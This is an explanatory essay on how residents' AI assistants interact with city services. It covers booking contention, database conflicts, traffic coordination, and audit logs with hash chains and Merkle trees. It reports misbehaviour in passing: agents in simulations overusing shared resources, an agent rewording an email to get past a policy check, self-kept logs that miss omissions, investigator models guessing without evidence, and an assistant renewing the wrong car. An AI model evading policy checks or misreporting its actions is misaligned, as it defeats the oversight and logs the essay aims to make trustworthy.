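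Suppose only half of the 10,000 residents have assistants that check the calendar every two seconds, and the other 5,000 check it by hand every ten minutes. The assistants send 2,500 requests a second, while the residents without them send about eight. Under first come, first served, the residents without assistants can expect to get less than one of the 200 places between them. If everyone enters a lottery instead, they can expect to get 100.

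The usual reply is that the old system wasn't fair either, because forms and legal language favoured people with time, education and confidence, and agents help people who couldn't manage them. The Local Government Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, told Peters that AI can make the service more accessible to people who struggle to put their concerns into words. Wrigleys Solicitors' *How Can Academy Trusts Proactively Prepare For And Respond To The Use* (2026) likewise welcomes complaints from parents who find written English difficult.

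This reply is right about many individuals, but the benefit isn't evenly spread. According to Wrigleys Solicitors, research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found that 54% of people who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service had used AI. Younger, better-educated and better-paid people were much more likely to have used it. If that pattern also holds for city services, agents may help some previously excluded people but give a larger advantage to people who were already doing well.

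How much this matters depends on whether one resident's success leaves less for others. If an agent helps a tenant report a broken boiler or claim a benefit she is entitled to, she gains and the city can try to add capacity. If it books her one of 200 appointments, someone else misses out. If everyone had an equally good agent, each resident would again have a 2% chance, the same as in a lottery, but the agents would send 5,000 requests a second to reach that result.

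Bringing back fees and in-person requirements would be the wrong response in both cases. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that these measures would probably stop most surges, and that governments may adopt them because they work quickly. But they fall hardest on residents who are poorer or less confident online, including some of the people agents have just begun to help.

The better choice for the registry is a lottery with one entry per person, open to applications by phone, at the counter or through an agent. A clerk can enter a caller's name in a minute or two, and that entry has the same chance as one from Ana's assistant. The registry would also learn how many people wanted an appointment, which it can't tell from a calendar that fills up in a fraction of a second. It could use that number to argue for another clerk.

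## Agents whose actions interfere with one another

A lottery can settle who gets a scarce appointment, but agents can also interfere with one another when there is enough for everyone. This happens when each agent acts correctly on the information it has but the combined result is wrong. For example, if two neighbours' assistants report Ana's streetlight at the same moment, the city may send two crews even though both reports are accurate.

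One way to tell these problems apart is to ask what would happen if the agents shared all their information and followed a common plan. The two assistants would send one report, and the problem would disappear. At the registry, 10,000 residents would still want 200 appointments, so the problem there is competition. In collusion, agents deliberately coordinate at someone else's expense, so the common plan itself causes the harm.

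*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals fail to work together, conflict happens when agents' goals differ, and collusion happens when agents cooperate but shouldn't. The paper also lists seven factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Most interference between residents' assistants is miscoordination, which a city can often prevent with ordinary database rules. Conflict between two departments' agents is harder to prevent, because someone has to decide which department's goal takes priority.

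### Two agents and one remaining permit

Suppose Ana wants a permit for a second car, and her zone has one left. A neighbour wants it too.

| Time | Ana's assistant | The neighbour's assistant | Permits left, according to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Reads that one permit is left | | 1 |
| 9:00:01 | | Reads that one permit is left | 1 |
| 9:00:02 | Claims it and sets the count to 0 | | 0 |
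| 9:00:03 | | Claims it and sets the count to 0 | 0 |

The city has now issued two permits for one space. The count looks right, so staff may not notice until Ana and her neighbour both need the space. The interference is that the city gave both of them the permit, not that they competed for it.

A version check prevents this. The database keeps a version number with each record and raises it after every change. An agent that wants to change the record has to send the version it read, and the database makes the change only if that version is still current. If both assistants read version 41, each claim might become this command:

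```sql
UPDATE zone_permits
SET remaining = remaining - 1, version = version + 1
WHERE zone = 'C' AND version = 41 AND remaining > 0;
```

The first claim changes the record to version 42. The second finds no record at version 41, so it changes nothing, and the server can tell the neighbour's assistant that the permit is gone. The database must perform the comparison and the change as one step. If the server checked the version first and wrote afterwards, another claim could change the record in between.

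With 40 permits left, a strict version check would cause needless refusals, because every sale would change the version and the server would refuse any assistant that had read the count before the latest sale. For a simple count, the condition `remaining > 0` is enough. Version checks matter more when an agent writes back something based on what it read. Suppose a clerk corrects the number plate on Ana's permit while her assistant is updating her address. If the assistant sends back the whole record from its earlier copy, it restores the wrong plate. A version check would refuse the update and make the assistant read the record again.

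Two agents can conflict even when they don't touch the same record. If the city allows one visitor permit per household, Ana and her husband might each ask an assistant to apply. Both assistants find that the household has no permit, and each creates a new record. Neither changes a record the other has read, so a version check on existing permits would accept both new ones. The database needs a rule that allows only one active visitor permit per address.

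An errand that involves two systems can also succeed in one and fail in the other. If the payment processor charges Ana and the permit database then rejects her claim, she has paid but has no permit. The city can avoid most such cases by holding the permit for a few minutes, charging her, and then confirming the permit. If the charge fails, the hold expires. If the hold expires before the charge goes through, the server has to refund her automatically, because her assistant may have stopped waiting for a reply.

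### A payment sent twice

An agent can interfere with its own earlier call. If the connection drops while Ana's assistant is renewing her permit, the assistant can't determine whether the city has already charged her. She may pay twice if it tries again, but her permit may expire if it doesn't.

An idempotency key is a label that marks a repeated call as the same request. It works like this:

1. Before the first call, the assistant's software generates a random key and saves it with the errand.
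2. The assistant sends the key along with the renewal.
3. The server records the key, renews the permit and saves the receipt.
4. If no reply arrives, the assistant sends the same renewal with the same key.
5. The server finds the key and returns the saved receipt without charging Ana again.

The single-use token described earlier already does this for Ana's renewal, because the permit database records the token's ID. A tool that accepts longer-lived tokens needs a separate key. The ID of an MCP request can't serve as the key, because a repeated call must carry a new ID.

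The assistant's software should create the key, not the language model. A model that no longer has a record of the first attempt might generate a new key, and the server would then treat the repeat as a new purchase. The server should also reject a reused key if the inputs differ, and return a saved receipt only to the original caller. If the repeat arrives while the first call is still running, the server should make it wait. The payment processor needs the same protection, because its connection to the city can also drop.

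An idempotency key doesn't help if Ana asks for the permit renewal on her phone and her husband asks for it on his laptop. Their assistants generate different keys, and each sends a valid request. To catch the duplicate, the city needs a rule about permits, such as refusing to renew one that doesn't expire for another eleven months.

### A thousand cars and two routes

Databases can prevent conflicting writes because every write reaches one place. Agents can also interfere through something no database controls, such as traffic.

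Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading downtown, each with an assistant that picks the route. There are two routes, and each takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The assistants all read the same travel times from the city's data server.

| What the assistants do | Cars on route A | Cars on route B | Time on A | Time on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 500 | 500 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
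| All follow a reading that A is faster | 1,000 | 0 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All follow the next reading | 0 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

Every assistant picks the route that was faster when it checked, so every driver takes 30 minutes instead of 20. Updated traffic data doesn't help if everyone responds to it at once, and drivers could keep switching between routes all morning.

Staggering the decisions breaks this loop. Suppose all the drivers plan to take route A, and the assistants reconsider in groups of 100, with a new reading after each group. Once five groups have switched, both routes take 20 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. If the readings lag by one group, a sixth group also switches and the times become 18 and 22 minutes, which is still far better than 10 and 30.

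Randomised advice works without any waiting. If each assistant tosses a coin, then 95% of the time the split will be within about 32 cars of equal, and both routes will take between 19.4 and 20.6 minutes. The odds need to be uneven when the routes differ. If roadworks add four minutes to route B, the right split is 600 cars on route A and 400 on route B, which gives 22 minutes on both. The city would have to work out and publish those odds, and the assistants would have to follow them. Drivers would have little reason to object, because neither route would be faster.

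A central coordinator could assign each car to a route and reduce the average time with the roadworks to 21.9 minutes by sending 550 cars along A and 450 along B. But drivers on B would take 23 minutes and those on A 21, so some would ignore their instructions. The coordinator would also need to know where everyone was going, and a fault in it would affect every driver. Randomised advice seems the better choice here, because the coordinator would save only six seconds per driver on average.

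Randomness works well for 1,000 cars because small deviations hardly matter, but it works badly for a few agents that each need a different job. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model eight targets to divide between them in ten steps. The copies acted simultaneously and couldn't communicate, and if both picked the same target, neither got it. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they finished only 40.7% of 150 trials. They often reasoned alike, chose the same target, noticed the collision, and revised their choices in the same way.

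Random choice couldn't make the agents reliable. If two agents choose at random among eight targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they collide is at least one in eight. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must avoid a collision at every step, as the number of targets falls from eight to six, four and then two. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. More randomness also made the agents worse at tasks that required both to choose the same target.

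Yuan and colleagues had more success when each agent worked out a division of the targets from the shared scene and its own label, such as "Leader" or "Follower". The pair then finished 99.3% of trials. The team was testing its own method, and the main tests used one model, but dividing up the work is a familiar idea. If public works had two agents scheduling crews for eight broken lamps, it could simply give each agent a list, because it controls both.

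### Departments with conflicting goals

Better information doesn't resolve a conflict between two agents with different goals. Suppose the transport department's agent keeps traffic moving on a main road, while the ambulance service's agent clears a path along a cross street. The ambulance agent turns the signal green for the cross street. Seconds later, the traffic agent detects a growing queue on the main road and switches the signal back. Both agents have permission to control the signal. A version check wouldn't stop the traffic agent, because it read the signal's current state before making the change.

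The city has to decide in advance which request takes precedence, and the signal's control system has to enforce that order. Ana's city might use these rules:

| Precedence | Request | Who may make it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safe crossing times and no conflicting greens | Nobody; the signal always applies them | Permanently |
| | An ambulance on an emergency call | The dispatch system | Until the ambulance passes, or two minutes at most |
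| | A late bus | The bus operator | One extension of a few seconds |
| Lowest | Smoother traffic | The transport department | Until a higher request arrives |

The time limits matter because an agent that crashes can't return control. The ranking doesn't settle every case. If two ambulances approach the same junction from different directions, a human dispatcher may have to decide which goes first.

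A public body should set the order of precedence, since that order determines who waits for whom. The vendors of the two agents have no authority to set it, and a vendor that wrote "top priority" into its agent's instructions would provoke its rivals to do the same. Neither MCP nor A2A provides an order of precedence. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A's extension mechanism could carry governance rules, but found that nobody had defined an extension for this. The city could write its order into the control system without waiting for such an extension.

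Language models are also too slow to control some equipment directly. Hatami and colleagues mention a protective relay in an electricity grid that works on a four-millisecond cycle. An agent could propose a new traffic signal plan for the evening rush, but conventional software should change the lights.

Agents from different departments can interfere with one another even when they don't use the same equipment. The public works agent might close a lane to repair Ana's streetlight on the day the traffic agent diverts cars down her street. Each agent changes only its own department's records, so no database detects a conflict. A shared calendar of street closures would prevent this if both agents had to check it before acting.

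### What researchers have tested on city services

Researchers have built agents that work across city systems on behalf of residents. For example, *UrbanAgent* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that calls city-related services through MCP and other tools. It tests the agent on 250 requests, including simple lookups, searches across several services, tasks in which one result feeds the next, choices under constraints, and requests with essential information missing.

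Using GPT-5-mini, UrbanAgent succeeded on 71% of the requests, compared with 61% for the best of four other ways of organising the same model and tools. The requests included 50 incomplete ones, where the right response was to ask a question. Of the 200 that could be carried out, UrbanAgent completed 64.0%, compared with 53.5% for the best alternative. Its lead shrank to two percentage points with another model, DeepSeek-V4-flash. With GPT-5-mini, it also used about three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per success as some of the alternatives. Language models without tools succeeded only 22% to 26% of the time.

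One request was for hotels near Kunming South Railway Station with rooms available from 12 to 15 July 2026. UrbanAgent checked several hotels and reported that none had rooms. The other four systems found hotels but didn't confirm availability for those dates.

These tests involve one agent at a time, mostly finding information and making plans. When facts can change, the benchmark checks the agent's answer against what the services returned during the same run. If an agent reported that a hotel had one room left and another agent booked it a second later, the answer would still count as correct. The results show that a single agent still fails about a third of feasible requests, but they can't show what happens when thousands of agents act on the same information.

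### Groups of agents sharing a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested groups of agents in GovSim, a simulation much simpler than a city. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. The lake collapses if fewer than five tons remain. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

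The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined after three months, GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 33.3% of runs. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, and the models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current assistants.

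Newer models still struggle with some versions of this problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy has to keep its own power supply running. It can see the level of the reserve, but it can't communicate with the other copies or see what they take. The researchers ran the experiment 180 times with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

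When the reserve could refill by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round and the agents needed 11, all three models preserved it. When it could refill by only 9.17, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They had alternatives, such as cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus, and a computed plan using the same options kept the reserve healthy. Each agent protected its current supply at the expense of its own future supply, and at least 93% of the energy shortfall came in the second half of the run.

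More reasoning didn't reliably help. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the scarcest condition with the models set to high reasoning effort. The reserve refills fastest at a certain level, and Gemini's average shortfall below that level dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%. GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim with a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without communication between agents. The shared resource lasted for an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds with ordinary reasoning, and 85.2% when the agents first considered what the task required of the group. This suggests that the problem comes partly from how agents approach a shared resource, and that a developer could reduce it through instructions alone.

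Agents that make their own rules can also reject the rules their group needs. In a version of GovSim from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed rules for a shared fishery, wrote them as short programs and voted on them. When the lake could no longer support everyone, the agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted them down. A city might prefer agents that don't expel one another, but the result is still a reason not to let departments' agents vote on whose actions take precedence.

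### A market where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid. With a perfect search system, some models came close to the best possible result for customers.

But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimated that the first offer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced the benefit to customers, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

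Suppose Ana's city lets residents' assistants request quotes from approved electricians. If assistants take the first quote, electricians will compete on the speed of their software, and the fastest firm may get more work than it can handle. The city could instead collect quotes for ten minutes and then send them together. The experiment gives some support for this approach, because several of the stronger models chose almost evenly among identical businesses shown in one list.

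### How far the simulations apply to cities

The simulations are better evidence about how groups of agents fail than about how often they would fail in a city. A group of four or five copies of one model is unlike thousands of assistants from competing developers. Magentic Marketplace used invented customers and businesses, and its agents didn't learn from earlier rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say their simplified energy reserve limits how directly their results apply to real systems.

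A city can also enforce limits, which the simulations usually leave out. In GovSim, only an agent's own restraint or pressure from the others stops it from taking too many fish. A permit database can reject the 201st permit in a zone that allows 200, even if the assistants coordinate badly. The simulation results are more relevant where the city can't enforce a limit so easily, as with road space or the time staff spend reading complaints.

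Some of the differences suggest that coordination would be harder in a city than in the simulations. The simulated agents dealt with one resource under simple rules, whereas a city's agents would deal with several connected systems, old records and people who change their minds. The simulated agents' failure to preserve a lake gives little reason to expect better coordination on city streets.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents over time as well as checking individual responses. Before opening a tool that writes data, a city could do this cheaply by copying the registry's booking system, filling it with invented residents, and letting a few hundred agents built on common models use it for a simulated month. The test could reveal double bookings, endless retries, or agents that all choose the same office, though it wouldn't predict exact failure rates.

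### When agents aren't independent

Risk estimates often assume that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose 10,000 assistants each renew a permit, with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong zone. If the errors are independent, staff can expect about 100 wrong permits, which they can probably correct in a few days. If all the assistants use the same model and misread the same sentence on the city's website, staff may see no errors for months and then 10,000 at once. The average risk is the same, but the city needs a very different plan. Using assistants from several developers may help less than it appears to, since Yuan and colleagues cite research showing that different language models often produce similar outputs.

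Agents that run separately may still not act independently, because a city's own services could give them a way to communicate. For example, if the city publishes the notes on streetlight reports, one agent can write text there that thousands of others read.

Limits on each agent aren't enough, because hundreds of agents can each stay within their limit and still do serious damage together. The city should also limit the total number of actions by all agents. If residents normally cancel 20 permits a day, the gateway could pause cancellations after 100 in a day and alert a member of staff, who would have to check the records to work out whether the requests were connected. Residents with a genuine reason to cancel could still do so by phone.

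## What an audit log must record and how it can be trusted

Staff need an audit log to work out whether 100 cancellations came from one faulty assistant or from 100 residents. The log records who did what, when and under whose authority, and is kept so that others can check it later.

### Debugging logs and agents' explanations

A debugging log helps programmers fix software. It might show that a database connection failed at 10:04, and nobody needs it once the fault is gone. MCP's Logging feature is for debugging, though its name may suggest an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes diagnostic messages that a server sends to the assistant, with levels from "debug" to "emergency". The server may send them only if the assistant asks for them, and they must not contain personal identifying information, so they couldn't show that an assistant had acted for Ana.

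The July revision deprecated the logging feature, which will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots, sampling and logging*, the proposal behind the change, argues that standard logging tools are mature and better suited. Cities don't lose an audit log, because MCP never had one. The specification recommends that assistants log their use of tools for audit purposes, but it doesn't list this among the security duties for servers.

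An agent can explain its action by writing "I chose the one-year permit because Ana prefers fewer renewals", but it generates that sentence in the same way as any other text. The log can include the explanation if it is labelled as the agent's own account. The explanation shouldn't be the only evidence of what Ana wanted.

### The entry for Ana's permit renewal

Suppose Ana's assistant renews her permit on 7 October with the token described earlier, which allows one renewal for at most $60. The city's entry might contain:

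| Field | Entry | Where the city gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 10:04:12 UTC | The gateway's clock |
| Person | `ana-7f3` | The token |
| Agent | `https://assistant.example/client.json` | The token |
| Agent version | ExampleAssistant 3.1 | The assistant's own claim |
| Grant relied on | `grant-90215` | The token's ID |
| Tool | `renew_permit`, version 12 | The request and the city's server |
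| Inputs | Permit P-20718, car KLM 482, one year | The request |
| Result | Renewed to 31 October 2027; $54 charged | The permit database and payment processor |
| Confirmation | Ana approved one renewal for up to $60 at 09:59:48 | The sign-in service |
| Linking identifier | `RN-88412` | The city's server |

The agent's version is the least reliable field in the log. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that assistants report their own name and version and that the protocol doesn't verify either. The version also doesn't show which language model was running, and only the developer knows this.

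Staff might leave out the inputs to save space, but without them the entry doesn't show which permit the assistant renewed. The IETF working group's draft on agent identity has this gap. Its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an e-mail's recipient, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an agent followed a rule, however many events the log contains.

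The entry includes the token's ID but not the token itself, because anyone who read the log could try to use the token. The confirmation field has to show where Ana gave her approval, because a "yes" from her assistant's software is weaker evidence than an approval on the city's own page.

The city should also log refused calls. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an e-mail, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and sends it after a person approves. A log with only the final e-mail can't show whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. The city should keep old versions of its tools and rules too, because otherwise an auditor in 2028 might judge Ana's renewal by the wrong fee.

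### Linking calls without a session

A renewal can take several calls, and MCP no longer has a session number to connect them. The request ID can't connect them, because a repeated call gets a new one. An ID also has to be unique only among the assistant's unanswered requests, so an assistant could reuse the same ID every day.

The city can create its own number instead:

1. The assistant calls `renew_permit`. The server creates the number `RN-88412`, puts it in `requestState`, and asks whether Ana wants a six-month or a one-year permit.
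2. The assistant repeats the call with her answer and returns `requestState` unchanged. The server reads the number from it.
3. The server passes the number to the payment processor and the permit database, which store it with the charge and the new expiry date.

Staff can then find every step by searching for `RN-88412`. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the same use of `requestState` for servers that need to match a question with its answer.

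An optional field called `traceparent` can link the city's log to records in other systems. It contains a trace ID that each system passes to the next, so the developer could use it to find the conversation behind a disputed renewal. But the trace ID may come from the assistant, which could omit it or reuse it for unrelated tasks. The city should record the trace ID but still rely on its own number.

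### Who should keep the log

No single party can observe the whole renewal.

| Who keeps the log | What it can record | What it can't observe | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer | Ana's request, the model's version and the calls to every service | What the city did after replying | That the assistant misread her request |
| The city's sign-in service | What Ana approved and which tokens it issued | What the assistant did with a token | That it issued a token without her approval |
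| The city's gateway | Every call that reached it, including refusals | Ana's conversation, and anything done on the website | That it let through a call it should have refused |
| The permit department | Every change to a permit, by any route | Which assistant made the call, unless the server passes this on | That a clerk changed the record by hand |

The developer has the fullest record but the strongest reason to leave things out when its assistant is at fault. A city that relies on that record also depends on the developer to share it. In the Medicare incident, for example, the Australian government appears to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI.

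The city also has reasons to hide its own mistakes, so no single administrator should be able to edit both the gateway's log and the permit department's. A small town with only one administrator for both systems could send a copy of the gateway's log to the county or an outside auditor each night.

### Checking a claim against several logs

A city might claim that residents approve every renewal their agents make. Zhao argues that nobody can verify such a claim until the city specifies the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and how to decide whether the claim holds. The city could instead say that every renewal made through its MCP server in October had prior approval, recorded by the sign-in service, for that permit and for an amount no lower than the fee charged.

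Zhao works through a similar claim about e-mails, using invented records. Applied to permits, the findings would be:

| What the auditor finds | Finding for that renewal |
|---|---|
| The gateway, sign-in service and permit database agree | It met the rule |
| The assistant recorded a "yes" from Ana, but the sign-in service's complete log contains no approval | It broke the rule |
| A storage migration destroyed the sign-in service's log for that hour | Nobody can tell |
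| The permit database contains a renewal that the gateway never logged | Nobody can tell until staff find out who made it |

A single renewal that broke the rule disproves the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to match every renewal and be confident that none is missing. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a failure in its own right, not as proof of a violation.

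### A hash chain with three entries

These comparisons are worth little if someone can quietly edit the logs. A hash, the kind of scrambled value that the sign-in sequence uses, can reveal such edits. Changing one character of a text produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text that gives the same one. In a hash chain, the city hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash. With invented and shortened values:

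| Entry | Content | What the city hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana approves a renewal for up to $60 | Entry 1 | `a41c` |
| 2 | The assistant calls `renew_permit` | Entry 2 and `a41c` | `7e09` |
| 3 | The city renews the permit and charges $54 | Entry 3 and `7e09` | `d2b6` |

If someone changes $60 to $600 in the first entry, its hash is no longer `a41c`, and the second entry's hash no longer matches either. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all three hashes, which changes the last one.

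An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, and the altered chain will pass every check. The city therefore has to give the latest hash to a body outside its control, such as a state archive. If it does this every hour, an administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected.

Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a small delay for a permit renewal.

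### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward for showing one resident that her entry is in the log. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, she would need data about every later entry. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. For four entries, where `H` is the hash function:

```text
A = H(entry 1)      B = H(entry 2)
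C = H(entry 3)      D = H(entry 4)

AB   = H(A + B)
CD   = H(C + D)
root = H(AB + CD)
```

Suppose entry 3 is Ana's and the state archive holds the root. The city gives her the entry along with `D` and `AB`. She hashes her entry to get `C`, combines it with `D` to get `CD`, then combines `AB` with `CD`. If the result matches the archive's root, her entry is in the log exactly as the city showed it to her.

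Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes long, which makes the proof about 640 bytes.

Ana receives hashes of other residents' entries but not the entries themselves. Someone could still guess a short entry, such as a neighbour's permit renewal, and check whether its hash matches. The city can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it and keeping that value secret from everyone else.

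### False and missing entries

Neither method can show that an entry was true when the city wrote it. If the server records a charge of $54 but the processor takes $72, the chain preserves the wrong figure.

Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish that a log is complete if the party under audit decides what goes into it. The argument is that different events can produce the same log. Suppose an assistant makes two approved renewals, and the software logs both. If the assistant also made a third renewal without approval and the software didn't log it, the log would be identical, so an auditor couldn't distinguish the two cases from the log alone.

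Zhao also cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and others that tested this in practice. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into logs that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small and the faults were deliberate, but the result is unsurprising.

A second record kept by someone else helps staff find gaps in the city's log. If the payment processor lists 41 charges and the log has 40 renewals, staff know that something is missing. Reading data is harder to check because it leaves no charge or new expiry date. The permit database has to record who opened Ana's file, since no later event will reveal it.

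### X-Road and Estonia's access records

Estonia keeps records of this kind for exchanges between public bodies. Its X-Road system, in use since 2001, lets organisations query one another's databases. Each organisation connects through a gateway called a security server, which signs outgoing messages with the organisation's key. The servers on both sides keep time-stamped records of the signed messages. If a permit office requests an address from the population register, each side can later use these records to prove what the other sent.

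The signature identifies the organisation, not the clerk or agent making the query. A message can also name a user, but the recipient relies on the sending organisation to name the right one. A city that adopted this design for agents would still need its own log entries for Ana and her assistant.

Estonia also lets residents inspect some of these records. The Data Tracker, a service on the state portal, shows them which public bodies have looked up their data and when. It covers only databases that have joined, so an empty list doesn't prove that nobody looked.

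Ana's city could offer a similar page, showing each time an assistant read or changed her permit record. She might notice a lookup she never asked for, which city staff would have no reason to question. The page would help only residents who check it. It would also need a strong sign-in, because anyone who broke into her account could read her history there.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

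*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes cases where investigators fail to reconstruct events because the logs are incomplete and scattered across several systems, with no guarantee that they haven't been altered.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this work with 64 saved actions by AI agents in a simulated bank. For example, an agent had read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The agents had used short labels, such as `in-3`, to list the inputs they relied on. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as investigators and had to find which earlier records contained the account number (or another chosen value) and which of those the agent had cited.

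The researchers sometimes withheld the table linking each label to a record. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited record without it, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Investigator | Unsupported claims without the table | Of those, correct guesses | Supported answers with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 28 | 22 | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 of 28 | 12 | 21 of 28 |

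Sonnet found every record that contained the chosen value, so its reports would have looked competent. Its many correct guesses make the problem harder to notice. If Ana disputes a charge, a guess about where her assistant got the fee is not evidence, even if it is correct, because a wrong guess would look the same.

In a separate comparison, Yun and colleagues added the agents' own explanations and cited labels to the tool logs. The additions didn't help the investigators find the chosen values. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, but these differences are too uncertain to show harm. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table.

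The study involved no human investigators, and because the researchers removed the table themselves, it can't show how often real logs lack one. It still supports a few simple steps: developers should save the table with the log, and investigators should use ordinary software for lookups and leave a question open when a record is missing. Some missing information can be recovered later, as when Nian and colleagues partly recovered information about responsibility in experiments without the conventional logs.

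### Privacy, retention and public records

A complete log worsens the privacy problem that identifying callers creates. Ana's log would show where she lives, what she drives, when she visited the registry, and that her father has a disabled permit. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on who can access it and how long it is kept. For example, the gateway could store the permit number and leave Ana's address in the permit database.

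Different entries need different retention periods. The city may have to keep payment records for years under its accounting rules, while a few weeks could be enough for a question about parking rules. Very short periods are risky for write actions, because residents often discover mistakes late. Ana might not notice a wrong number plate until she gets a fine months later.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the calculation. The city can avoid this by storing the entries elsewhere and building the chain from hashes, each computed from an entry and a random value. When an entry's retention period ends, staff delete the entry and its random value but keep the hash. The chain can still be verified, and nobody can recover the entry's contents from the hash.

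Both the people recorded in a log and the wider public may be entitled to request information from it. Under EU data protection law, Ana can generally ask for a copy of the personal data the city holds about her, including log entries linked to her. Public-records laws, such as those of US states, can also let journalists and neighbours request government records, with exemptions that vary by place. A reporter may have good reason to ask how often agents made wrong renewals, but not to see the record of Ana's renewal.

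Replacing her name with `ana-7f3` wouldn't protect her if the released entries also contained her number plate or the exact time of an appointment. The city could publish counts by tool, developer and result, and give auditors controlled access to individual entries. It should decide this before the first request arrives, because separating personal fields is much easier when designing a log than when redacting a million entries.

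### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

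Whether a city system is covered depends on what it does. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and AI used as a safety component in road traffic. In an EU city, an agent that judged applications for housing assistance would probably be covered. A server that passes on Ana's parking renewal probably wouldn't be, especially if it contains no AI. The city would still have the ordinary reasons to log the renewal, as well as any duties under accounting and data protection law.

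Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't specify which records are needed to check a claim such as "a resident approved every payment". In September 2026, a more detailed international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. A city that buys a system before these standards are ready will have to put its own list of fields to log in the contract.

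## Who answers for what an agent did

Suppose Ana's assistant renews her parking permit for a car she sold last year. The city's log is complete and unaltered, and within minutes staff can find the call, the assistant that made it and the approval for it. But Ana has no permit for the car she drives, and she has received three parking fines.

The log gives the city traceability, meaning it can work out what happened and through whom. Accountability is a duty to explain an action to the people it affected and to correct it if it was wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm. A clerk could fix Ana's permit and cancel her fines even if no law requires the city to pay her, and an insurer could pay her without anyone explaining the mistake. Even a perfect log provides only traceability. It can be evidence of who should have prevented the mistake, but it doesn't settle that question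 or ensure that anyone explains the mistake, corrects it or pays for the harm.

### The wrong vehicle

Ana had asked her assistant to "sort out my parking" and attached a photo of the papers in her glove compartment. South notes that agents can take instructions from images as well as text. The assistant took the number plate from an old registration document. The permit cost $54 and the fines $195, so Ana has lost $249.

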